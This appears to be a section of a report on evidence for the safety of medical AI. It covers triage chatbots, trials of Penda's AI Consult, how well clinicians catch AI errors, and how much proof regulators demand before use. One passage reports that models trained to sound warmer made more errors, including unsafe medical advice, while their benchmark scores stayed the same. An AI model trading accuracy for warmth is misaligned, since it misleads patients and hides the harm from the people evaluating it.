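People without a language model chose the level of care about as well as people using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher. The models contained the relevant medical information, but users didn't get it from them.

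The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. Across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the model saw the whole scenario. The rate fell partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the important facts, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. The larger loss came afterwards, when at most about half of the people who had seen a relevant condition included one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

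The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The two usual cheap tests, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions, while their users scored below 20% on the scenarios. The simulated patients were too articulate and too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real people's choices varied.

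The study used only ten scenarios, and its participants were imagining symptoms, not frightened or in pain. It tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The scoring also counts all wrong levels of care equally, so going to an urgent clinic instead of a hospital is scored the same as staying at home. People who searched the web also chose the right level of care only about 43% of the time. The study therefore shows that these models didn't improve on a poor baseline, but it doesn't show that they made people's decisions about care more dangerous.

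### A language model as a clinician's assistant

Trained users might do better. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes a clinician enters during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

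*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had a decision support tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Eight days later, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

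*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a trial that measured how patients fared. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. A panel of doctors decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the adjustment reversed the direction of the result, neither figure is strong evidence that the tool helped or harmed patients.

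One reason the tool prevented so many errors but changed so little for patients is that the reviewers' standard was strict. The published figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, yet nearly all patients felt better within eight days. Most of these errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, have no effect a patient would notice in that time. The reviewers also judged the care from written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care.

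Patients' reports can make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients seem to have been more satisfied when they got the drugs they expected.

The trial's abstract says the assistance "was safe", a stronger claim than its data support. With the tool, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 without it, far too few to detect a moderate increase. In their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety, and estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

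### Chatbots that patients use without a clinician

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public in January 2026. The company says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people with alarming symptoms will ask it about them anyway. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the first independent test in February, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and put each to the chatbot in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. In 52% of its answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department.

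This figure represents 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 came from four cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. Repeating each case in 16 versions adds little independent evidence about other emergencies, so the figure is a poor guide to them. When the researchers tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot recommended emergency care in all 128 answers. It seems weaker at recognizing emergencies that depend on how an illness is progressing. In one asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing adequately, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

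A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objects that ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and was not allowed to ask questions. In a normal conversation it could have asked whether the inhaler was helping, or told the patient to go to hospital if it wasn't. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also gave the chatbot clear and complete descriptions, which real patients often don't. The restrictions on answers probably make the measured failure rate too high and the clear descriptions make it too low, so 52% is not a usable estimate of how often the chatbot fails in practice.

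The test's findings about suicide are more troubling, because they concern a safeguard that should work in any format. One patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether he needs help. The banner appeared in only four of 14 further versions of such cases.

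Other chatbots have failed less often in tests on urgent cases, but their failure rates are still not low. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk answers from each model, four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 recommended care that was not urgent enough. With so few answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that the best of its three chatbots gave a complete response to a crisis in 12 of 30 cases.

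The developers of another assistant set their limits before testing it, which makes the result easier to interpret. One limit was that the upper confidence bound on the share of urgent cases missed had to be below 5%. The assistant failed this test, according to *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. It missed 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9%, with an upper bound of 9.8%, and could have missed no more than about 11 to pass. It easily met its limit for sending people to more urgent care than they needed, so its developers may have room to make it more cautious.

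All these tests measure advice, and people don't always follow advice. In one study covered by the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of the people whom an AI tool had classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. None of the studies in the review reported a serious injury caused by the tools, but the studies were small. One had 877 assessments, and even if none of those led to a serious injury, the true rate could still be more than three per 1,000.

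Randomised trials of patient chatbots exist, but they don't necessarily measure harm. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* randomly assigned 2,113 people in China to see a doctor with or without using a chatbot first. Those who used it knew more about their health afterwards. This result is worthwhile, but it doesn't help people decide whether to trust a chatbot's advice about chest pain.

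### When human oversight helps

Companies and hospitals often answer doubts about medical AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this safeguard worked with the first version of Penda's AI Consult, which clinicians used in 2024. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the tool for advice, and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115. In 67 of those visits, the clinician's final notes fully or partly reflected the advice, so clinicians kept out only 42% of the potentially harmful recommendations. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

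If the pharmacist in the earlier safety case caught 42% of wrong doses instead of 99%, the hospital would injure a patient about every 17 days instead of every 1,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, because many of the harmful outputs failed to mention a serious possible diagnosis, and a clinician who hadn't thought of it either would appear to have adopted the AI's omission. But a pharmacist can also overlook the same thing as the AI.

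The tool also led clinicians to address a risk in their original notes in 118 visits, nearly twice the number in which they adopted harmful advice. But reviewers found such risks in several hundred visits, so the tool removed only about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted more than half of the tool's harmful advice. They would have benefited much more from the tool if they had been better at telling its good advice from its bad.

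Penda had earlier audited 100 cases itself and found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of the tool's output was harmful, as the later review found, the chance of that result was less than one in 1,000. The auditors may have counted only serious problems, which the review found in 2.5% of cases, and a clean audit would then be unlikely but quite possible. A safety figure depends heavily on who decides what counts as harmful.

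Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. All of them could see the scan, so having independent information is not enough to prevent these errors if people see the machine's answer before forming their own.

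People also reject good advice. In the Penda trial, experts judged about 92% of the advice behind 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only a fifth of cases. Management can change this. At first in the earlier study, visits ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often when clinicians could see the alerts as when they couldn't. After Penda fixed delays in the software, began coaching clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues, the share of such visits among clinicians who could see the alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%.

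*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were better at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better, probably because people then overruled the AI when it was right. Bean and colleagues cite two medical examples, one with radiologists and one with physicians, in which doctors using AI did worse than the AI alone.

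These experiments mostly measure average performance, but a person checking the AI is there to catch its worst errors, so the results don't justify removing that person once the AI is more accurate. A pharmacist who wrongly changes a few harmless doses but stops a fatal one lowers the average score and makes the hospital safer. The experiments do show that a hospital can't assume its staff will catch such errors.

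Oversight may also get worse the longer people rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced a system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, the doctors are a weaker backup when the system fails, even though randomised trials have found that colonoscopy AI helps while it is switched on.

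Penda's experience suggests that this loss isn't inevitable. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed roughly level among the others. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes, or at least to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts. AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already made and gives a reason, while colonoscopy AI points to a growth before the doctor has found it. That difference might explain why Penda's clinicians improved and the colonoscopy doctors got worse, but nobody has tested it in a direct comparison.

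MASAI is the clearest success for oversight, and its result holds even if radiologists are prone to these problems. The trial compared complete ways of working, so its results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the AI. A trial like this doesn't need a separate estimate of how many errors people catch.

### A trial for one use

The same approach could establish whether a chatbot can safely advise adults about seeking emergency care. Suppose about two in every 1,000 people who look for advice about a new symptom now suffer serious harm because they get care too late. The safety claim might be that offering them the chatbot adds no more than 0.5 cases per 1,000. Both figures are assumptions, and a pilot study would have to measure the current rate of harm.

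A national health service could recruit people who visit its website with a new symptom, randomly offer half of them the chatbot, and let the rest do whatever they would have done without it. This is the right comparison if the chatbot would be added to existing services. If it would replace a nurse's phone line, the comparison group would have to be people who spoke to a nurse. The researchers should compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored the chatbot's advice, because one way it can fail is by giving advice that people don't follow.

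The researchers would then count deaths, lasting injuries and dangerously late emergency treatment, using hospital and death records for the following 30 days. Phone calls would miss too many people, including those who had died. Penda's first study reached only about 40% of patients. Doctors who didn't know which group a person was in would decide whether earlier care would probably have prevented the harm. The researchers would also have to count unnecessary emergency visits, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would rarely miss an emergency but could overwhelm the hospitals.

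The size of the trial depends mostly on how much extra harm the service is prepared to rule out. These figures assume 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing if the chatbot is exactly as safe as the alternative:

| Largest acceptable increase per 1,000 people | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 99,000 | 198,000 |
| 0.2 | 617,000 | 1.2 million |

The trial in the middle row would be about twice the size of MASAI, which is large but feasible for a service that millions of people use. The trial could be much smaller if it recruited only people with chest pain, breathlessness or a sudden severe headache. If one in 100 of them currently suffered serious harm, about 20,000 people in each group would be enough to rule out a 25% increase, the same relative margin as in the middle row. The result would apply only to people with those symptoms.

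The chatbot should pass two tests before the trial of 198,000 patients begins. The first should use written cases, with a limit set in advance, and include many emergencies that depend on how the illness is progressing. The second should be like Bean and colleagues' test, with several hundred members of the public, who would have to do at least as well with the chatbot as without it. Once the trial began, an independent board would review the harm in each group at fixed points, starting after the first 1,000 people, as in the Penda trial, and could stop the trial early.

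The trial also needs a rule that the developer keep one version unchanged until the last person has been followed up, except for urgent safety fixes, which the board would review.

The trial's result should not automatically be applied to newer versions of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7, the type of software that MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past scans from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update was better on average but no better on the cancers that people had missed, where a better program would make the most difference.

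The service would therefore test each new version of the chatbot on the written cases, with fresh ones added, and again with members of the public. If the new version passed, the service would give it to a random half of its users, leave the rest on the old version, and keep counting harm the same way. At 10,000 consultations a day, it would take about 20 days to enroll 198,000 people and another 30 to follow them up. The service would go back to the old version if the board saw more harm with the new one. Opening the chatbot to a new group of users, such as children, would require a new trial against ordinary care.

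## Whether proof must come before use, and who must supply it

A trial of 198,000 people could show whether a chatbot gives safe advice about emergency care, but a company can offer a general-purpose chatbot to the public without running one. Finding out whether it hurts people is then left to others, who may not do it. Much of the disagreement about AI safety is about the *burden of proof*, meaning who has to produce the evidence and what happens while it is missing. A system without evidence stays out of use if the burden is on the developer, but stays in use if regulators or injured people must first show that it does harm.

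Some people want developers to prove that a system is safe before anyone relies on it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. Others would leave the decision to each field's regulators, who can judge one use at a time. One argument against waiting for proof at all is that people die in the meantime.

### Proof before use

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence and never approved it. She could withhold approval without showing that the drug was dangerous, because the company had to show that it was safe. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

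Developers of AI are also in the best position to supply evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. Harm from a product often falls on people other than its developer, so the developer has less reason to look for it than customers would like. Requiring evidence before the product can be sold gives the developer a strong reason to investigate.

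Proof before use is often weaker than Kelsey's example suggests. Manufacturers bring most AI medical devices to the US market by showing that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. For a program that reads scans, that can mean testing it on stored images, without following any patients. The MASAI trial of breast screening went well beyond this.

Aircraft makers can't test long enough to show that a catastrophic failure will happen no more than once in a billion hours, so regulators also rely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system. That works only if someone examines the evidence properly. Boeing made MCAS, flight-control software on its 737 MAX, more powerful during development. Some of the responsible staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know about the change, and the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's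 own employees. Two crashes involving MCAS, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had the burden of proof throughout, but that didn't help because nobody independent had tested its assumptions.

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe for everything people might ask of it, so a rule requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A developer can supply proof only for a stated use, such as setting drug doses for adults on a hospital ward. Somebody therefore has to decide which uses need proof, and stop people from using the model for those that need it but don't have it.

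### What regulators ask for today

The table gives US rules for devices, aircraft and cars, but European Union rules for general-purpose models, because the US has no comparable federal law.

| Product | Evidence required before use | Who checks it | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | For most moderate-risk devices, evidence that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. For the highest-risk devices, reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies | The FDA, before sale | The manufacturer needs a new review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes |
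| Airliner component | Analysis and tests showing that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, plus evidence about how engineers developed the software | The FAA, which delegates some checks to manufacturers' staff | The manufacturer must show that the changed design still meets the rules, and major changes need approval |
| Driverless car | The manufacturer's own certification that the vehicle meets federal standards. Some states, including California, also require a permit | The federal road safety regulator, mostly after sale, and state agencies that issue permits | No federal approval, but the company must recall vehicles with a safety defect. Some changes need a new state permit |
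| General-purpose model | Technical documentation. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, secure them and report serious incidents | The developer does the tests, and the European Commission can demand information and enforce the rules | The duties continue, but a new version needs no approval |

Only makers of medical devices and aircraft generally need a regulator's agreement before the public is exposed to the product. Federal car standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. Most of the evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people therefore came after they started carrying passengers. A state can still use its permit to put the burden of proof back on the company, as California did in November when it banned the taxis from freeways without waiting for an injury.

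The last column matters most for language models, because developers change them often and a change that seems harmless can affect safety. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A manufacturer that made this change to an approved medical device would have to consider whether it needed a new review, while the developer of an ordinary chatbot can make it right away.

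A full trial for every update would be impractical, and the FDA's advance plans are a sensible compromise. The manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass, and the agency reviews the plan once. This suits a program if a fixed set of tests can catch its errors. For a chatbot, the plan would also have to include tests with members of the public.

### Judging each use separately

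Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who studied the reliability of agents, think safety is a property of how a model is used rather than of the model itself. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread the way electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control, even if it eventually transforms the economy.

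They argue that whether a model's output will do harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the person is selling shoes or trying to steal a password. Email filters and staff training can stop the theft without making the model useless to the shoe seller. Similarly, a dose calculation that is harmless in a student's homework is dangerous on a ward where nobody checks it.

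Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes are costly. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Driverless cars took more than 20 years because developers couldn't safely let them learn from millions of crashes. Most high-risk fields also have regulators whose rules apply whether or not AI is involved, and governments can add rules when a new danger appears. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, US regulators introduced new automatic pauses in trading.

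Their most detailed medical example, a program for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is less reassuring. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, built the program. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because it used a doctor's earlier prescription of antibiotics as a clue. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why hospitals are right to be cautious about complex models. But hundreds of US hospitals were already using the program when outside researchers reported its failures in 2021, so professional caution had not prevented its use.

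The larger problem is that many people now use general-purpose models for high-stakes purposes without any organisation having decided to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, but health advice from chatbots may well be a counterexample. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI for work and learning. Nobody has measured how many of them ask about symptoms that could be urgent, or how often the answers lead to serious harm. If, to use invented rates, one in 100 asked each week and one answer in 10,000 led to serious harm, about 1,000 people a week would be seriously harmed, with no hospital or regulator having approved the use.

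One defense of the essay is that asking a chatbot about chest pain is no different from searching the web, which people have done for years without approval. The comparison is fair, and banning chatbots from discussing symptoms would be excessive. But when people can consult chatbots on their own, the caution of doctors and hospitals protects only those already in their care.

Device law is hard to apply here because it depends largely on what the manufacturer says a product is for, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by classing software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. A hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into such a system takes on the duties of its developer, but a person who asks the same chatbot the same question at home does not.

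US law also leaves some software for clinicians outside device regulation if they can independently review the reasons for its advice. This exemption relies on clinicians to catch harmful advice, but Penda's clinicians let through more than half of the potentially harmful advice they received.

Regulators could close part of the gap by basing requirements on how people use a model. A developer can see roughly how many of its users ask about chest pain, and a rule could require evidence of safety once that number passes a threshold. The developer might respond by making the chatbot refuse all medical questions, which would also do harm. The rule would therefore need to accept evidence that the chatbot is at least as safe as what people would otherwise do.

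### What waiting costs

Requiring proof can also cost lives if the system would have prevented deaths in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra, co-author of the calculation of how far driverless cars must drive to prove themselves, made this argument with David Groves in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Their model compares future road deaths with and without driverless cars. In simplified form, it calculates each year's deaths as

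*M* × ((1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *r*),

where *M* is the number of miles people travel, *a* is the share that driverless cars cover, *h* is the death rate per mile with human drivers and *r* is the rate with driverless cars. All four can change from year to year. The model does not forecast any of them, as RAND stresses, but works out what follows from the user's assumptions.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves examined 500 futures for driverless cars. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500, and in the near term in most of them. In one future, Americans can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators make everyone wait until 2040, when the cars are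 nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

In a rough version of the calculation, there would be 40,000 road deaths a year without driverless cars, and adoption and safety both rise in straight lines. Early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 430,000. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early release saves so many more lives mainly because driverless cars are already common by the time they become very safe.

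The same calculation suggests that releasing the cars slightly too early need not be a disaster. If they were 10% more dangerous than human drivers for the first five years, while their share of traffic grew to 10%, they would cause about 1,000 extra deaths in total. That would be terrible, but small compared with the lives saved later, provided the cars improved. If they stayed 10% more dangerous and still reached 80% of miles driven, they would cause 3,200 extra deaths every year.

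Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when more people use them, which was reasonable for systems that learn from driving. But Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, but said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached either standard. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of a driverless-vehicle company, and says that he had no influence on the research.

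Neither future has happened. Waymo released its taxis gradually, in a few cities, and by June 2026 they had driven about as many miles in total as all US drivers together cover in 45 minutes. The gradual release limited how many people a mistake could hurt while the company collected evidence. But it also put off most of the life-saving the taxis might do nationally.

The argument about delay applies only to a system that would benefit people. Waymo now has good evidence of a benefit. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who didn't, so keeping those chatbots from patients would have denied them no benefit that the experiment could detect. A newer chatbot may do better, but its developer would have to show this before claiming that delaying it would lead to deaths.

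### Whether the average driver is a high enough standard

Both of RAND's scenarios compare driverless cars with the average driver, but that average is made worse by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. About 30% of US road deaths happen in crashes involving a drunk driver, although drunk drivers cover only a small share of miles. The death rate for sober drivers is therefore roughly 30% below average, and a car 10% safer than average would be nearly 30% more deadly than the typical sober driver.

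Such a car could still save lives overall if its users would otherwise drive drunk, but a careful driver would increase her own risk by switching to it. The average is therefore a reasonable standard for deciding whether a country benefits, but a poor one for deciding whether the car is safe for a particular driver.

A lower total can also hide harm to particular people. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 80 in cars and 20 among pedestrians. If driverless cars changed these figures to 60 and 30, total deaths would fall by 10% while pedestrian deaths rose by half. The pedestrians get none of the convenience of driverless cars and never agreed to the risk. RAND's model would count this as an improvement because it adds all the deaths together.

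The law doesn't let human drivers offset a mistake with a good overall record either. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can't avoid the fine by showing that he has fewer crashes than average. Regulators take the same approach when they order Waymo to fix a particular fault despite the company's good record.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average driver, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is probably large enough to meet a standard like that on the streets where it has driven. The choice of standard matters much more for a car only slightly safer than the average driver.

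The human baseline is even lower for health advice. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who searched the web chose the wrong level of care more often than not. A chatbot should have to do better than they did if it would replace a nurse on the phone or if its makers advertise it as expert.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of the same problem when they write rules. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Rules made early may be useless or harmful and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The problem is worse than in older industries because developers can't yet give reliable numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular kind of harm.

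This question became a public dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They worried that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also called for more transparency, reporting of harm after release, and an advance plan for how governments should respond if particular evidence appears.

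Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding evidence before regulating can stop anyone from getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers they discover, because the documents could help an opponent in court, and a company may be better off not knowing about such dangers if the law requires no records.

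They add that a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board. At 95% confidence, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues avoid the dilemma by separating two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring records and reports. Food law does both, by banning certain ingredients and requiring nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but think it is a reason to require reports sooner. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection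 and incident reports. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the US federal government one.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves asked for transparency and incident reporting. They said their high standard was for highly committal policy, and a reporting duty is not highly committal. Several of them have since called for governments to make major developers disclose more about their safety practices. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also said that reporting by developers would greatly help research on risk.

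The two groups still disagree about when a rule has enough evidence behind it. Bommasani and colleagues objected that there was no solid evidence for the thresholds, usually based on the computing power used in training, that determine which models a law covers. Casper and colleagues think a poor threshold does little damage if it only causes some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer for reporting rules, but computing power is the wrong measure for high-stakes uses, because a small model that sets drug doses can injure more people than a huge one that writes advertisements.

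Casper and colleagues allege that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement failed to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and oil industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check someone's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, draws on the same history without suggesting that AI companies share those industries' motives. It concludes that evidence for policy can include simulations, past cases and scientific reasoning as well as harm that has already happened.

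Regulators also depend on what interested parties choose to tell them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that people submit when US agencies ask for public comments on AI. It identifies one group as "issue advocates", who support a particular policy and submit evidence that narrows the choice. It also notes that no single body can form an expert consensus on AI. A regulator that collects its own data depends less on such submissions.

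Reports from developers would still miss much of the harm in medicine, because a company rarely learns what happened to the people its chatbot advised. Hospitals could find out more by asking emergency patients whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming in. Adding that question to emergency department records would cost little and restrict nobody's use of AI. Researchers would learn which cases to investigate and how common they are, though the answers wouldn't prove that the advice had done any harm.

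### What governments have chosen

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring proof before use. Before selling AI for listed high-risk uses, companies must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is suitably accurate. For most of these uses, the company assesses its own system. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

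The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI have not started. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure, education and employment, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than two weeks before the deadline. The European Commission now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the delay for products is one year.

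The Commission's reason for the delay is that technical standards should be ready before the rules apply. This is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement if nobody has agreed how to measure it. But the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies another 16 months to introduce systems for the listed uses that may never have to meet these duties. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

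The same regulation moves some decisions to the regulators of particular products, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery will no longer come under the AI Act's full high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by August 2028. If it does this well, a factory will have the same protection with only one set of safety rules to follow.

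US states have mostly chosen the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which outsiders have had little chance to do. But most developers' plans deal with catastrophes, so a company could pass its audit without anyone measuring how often its chatbot misjudges chest pain.

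The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may improve how the companies supervise their own work, but a hospital that wants to use one of their models will still have to measure the model's error rate on its own patients.
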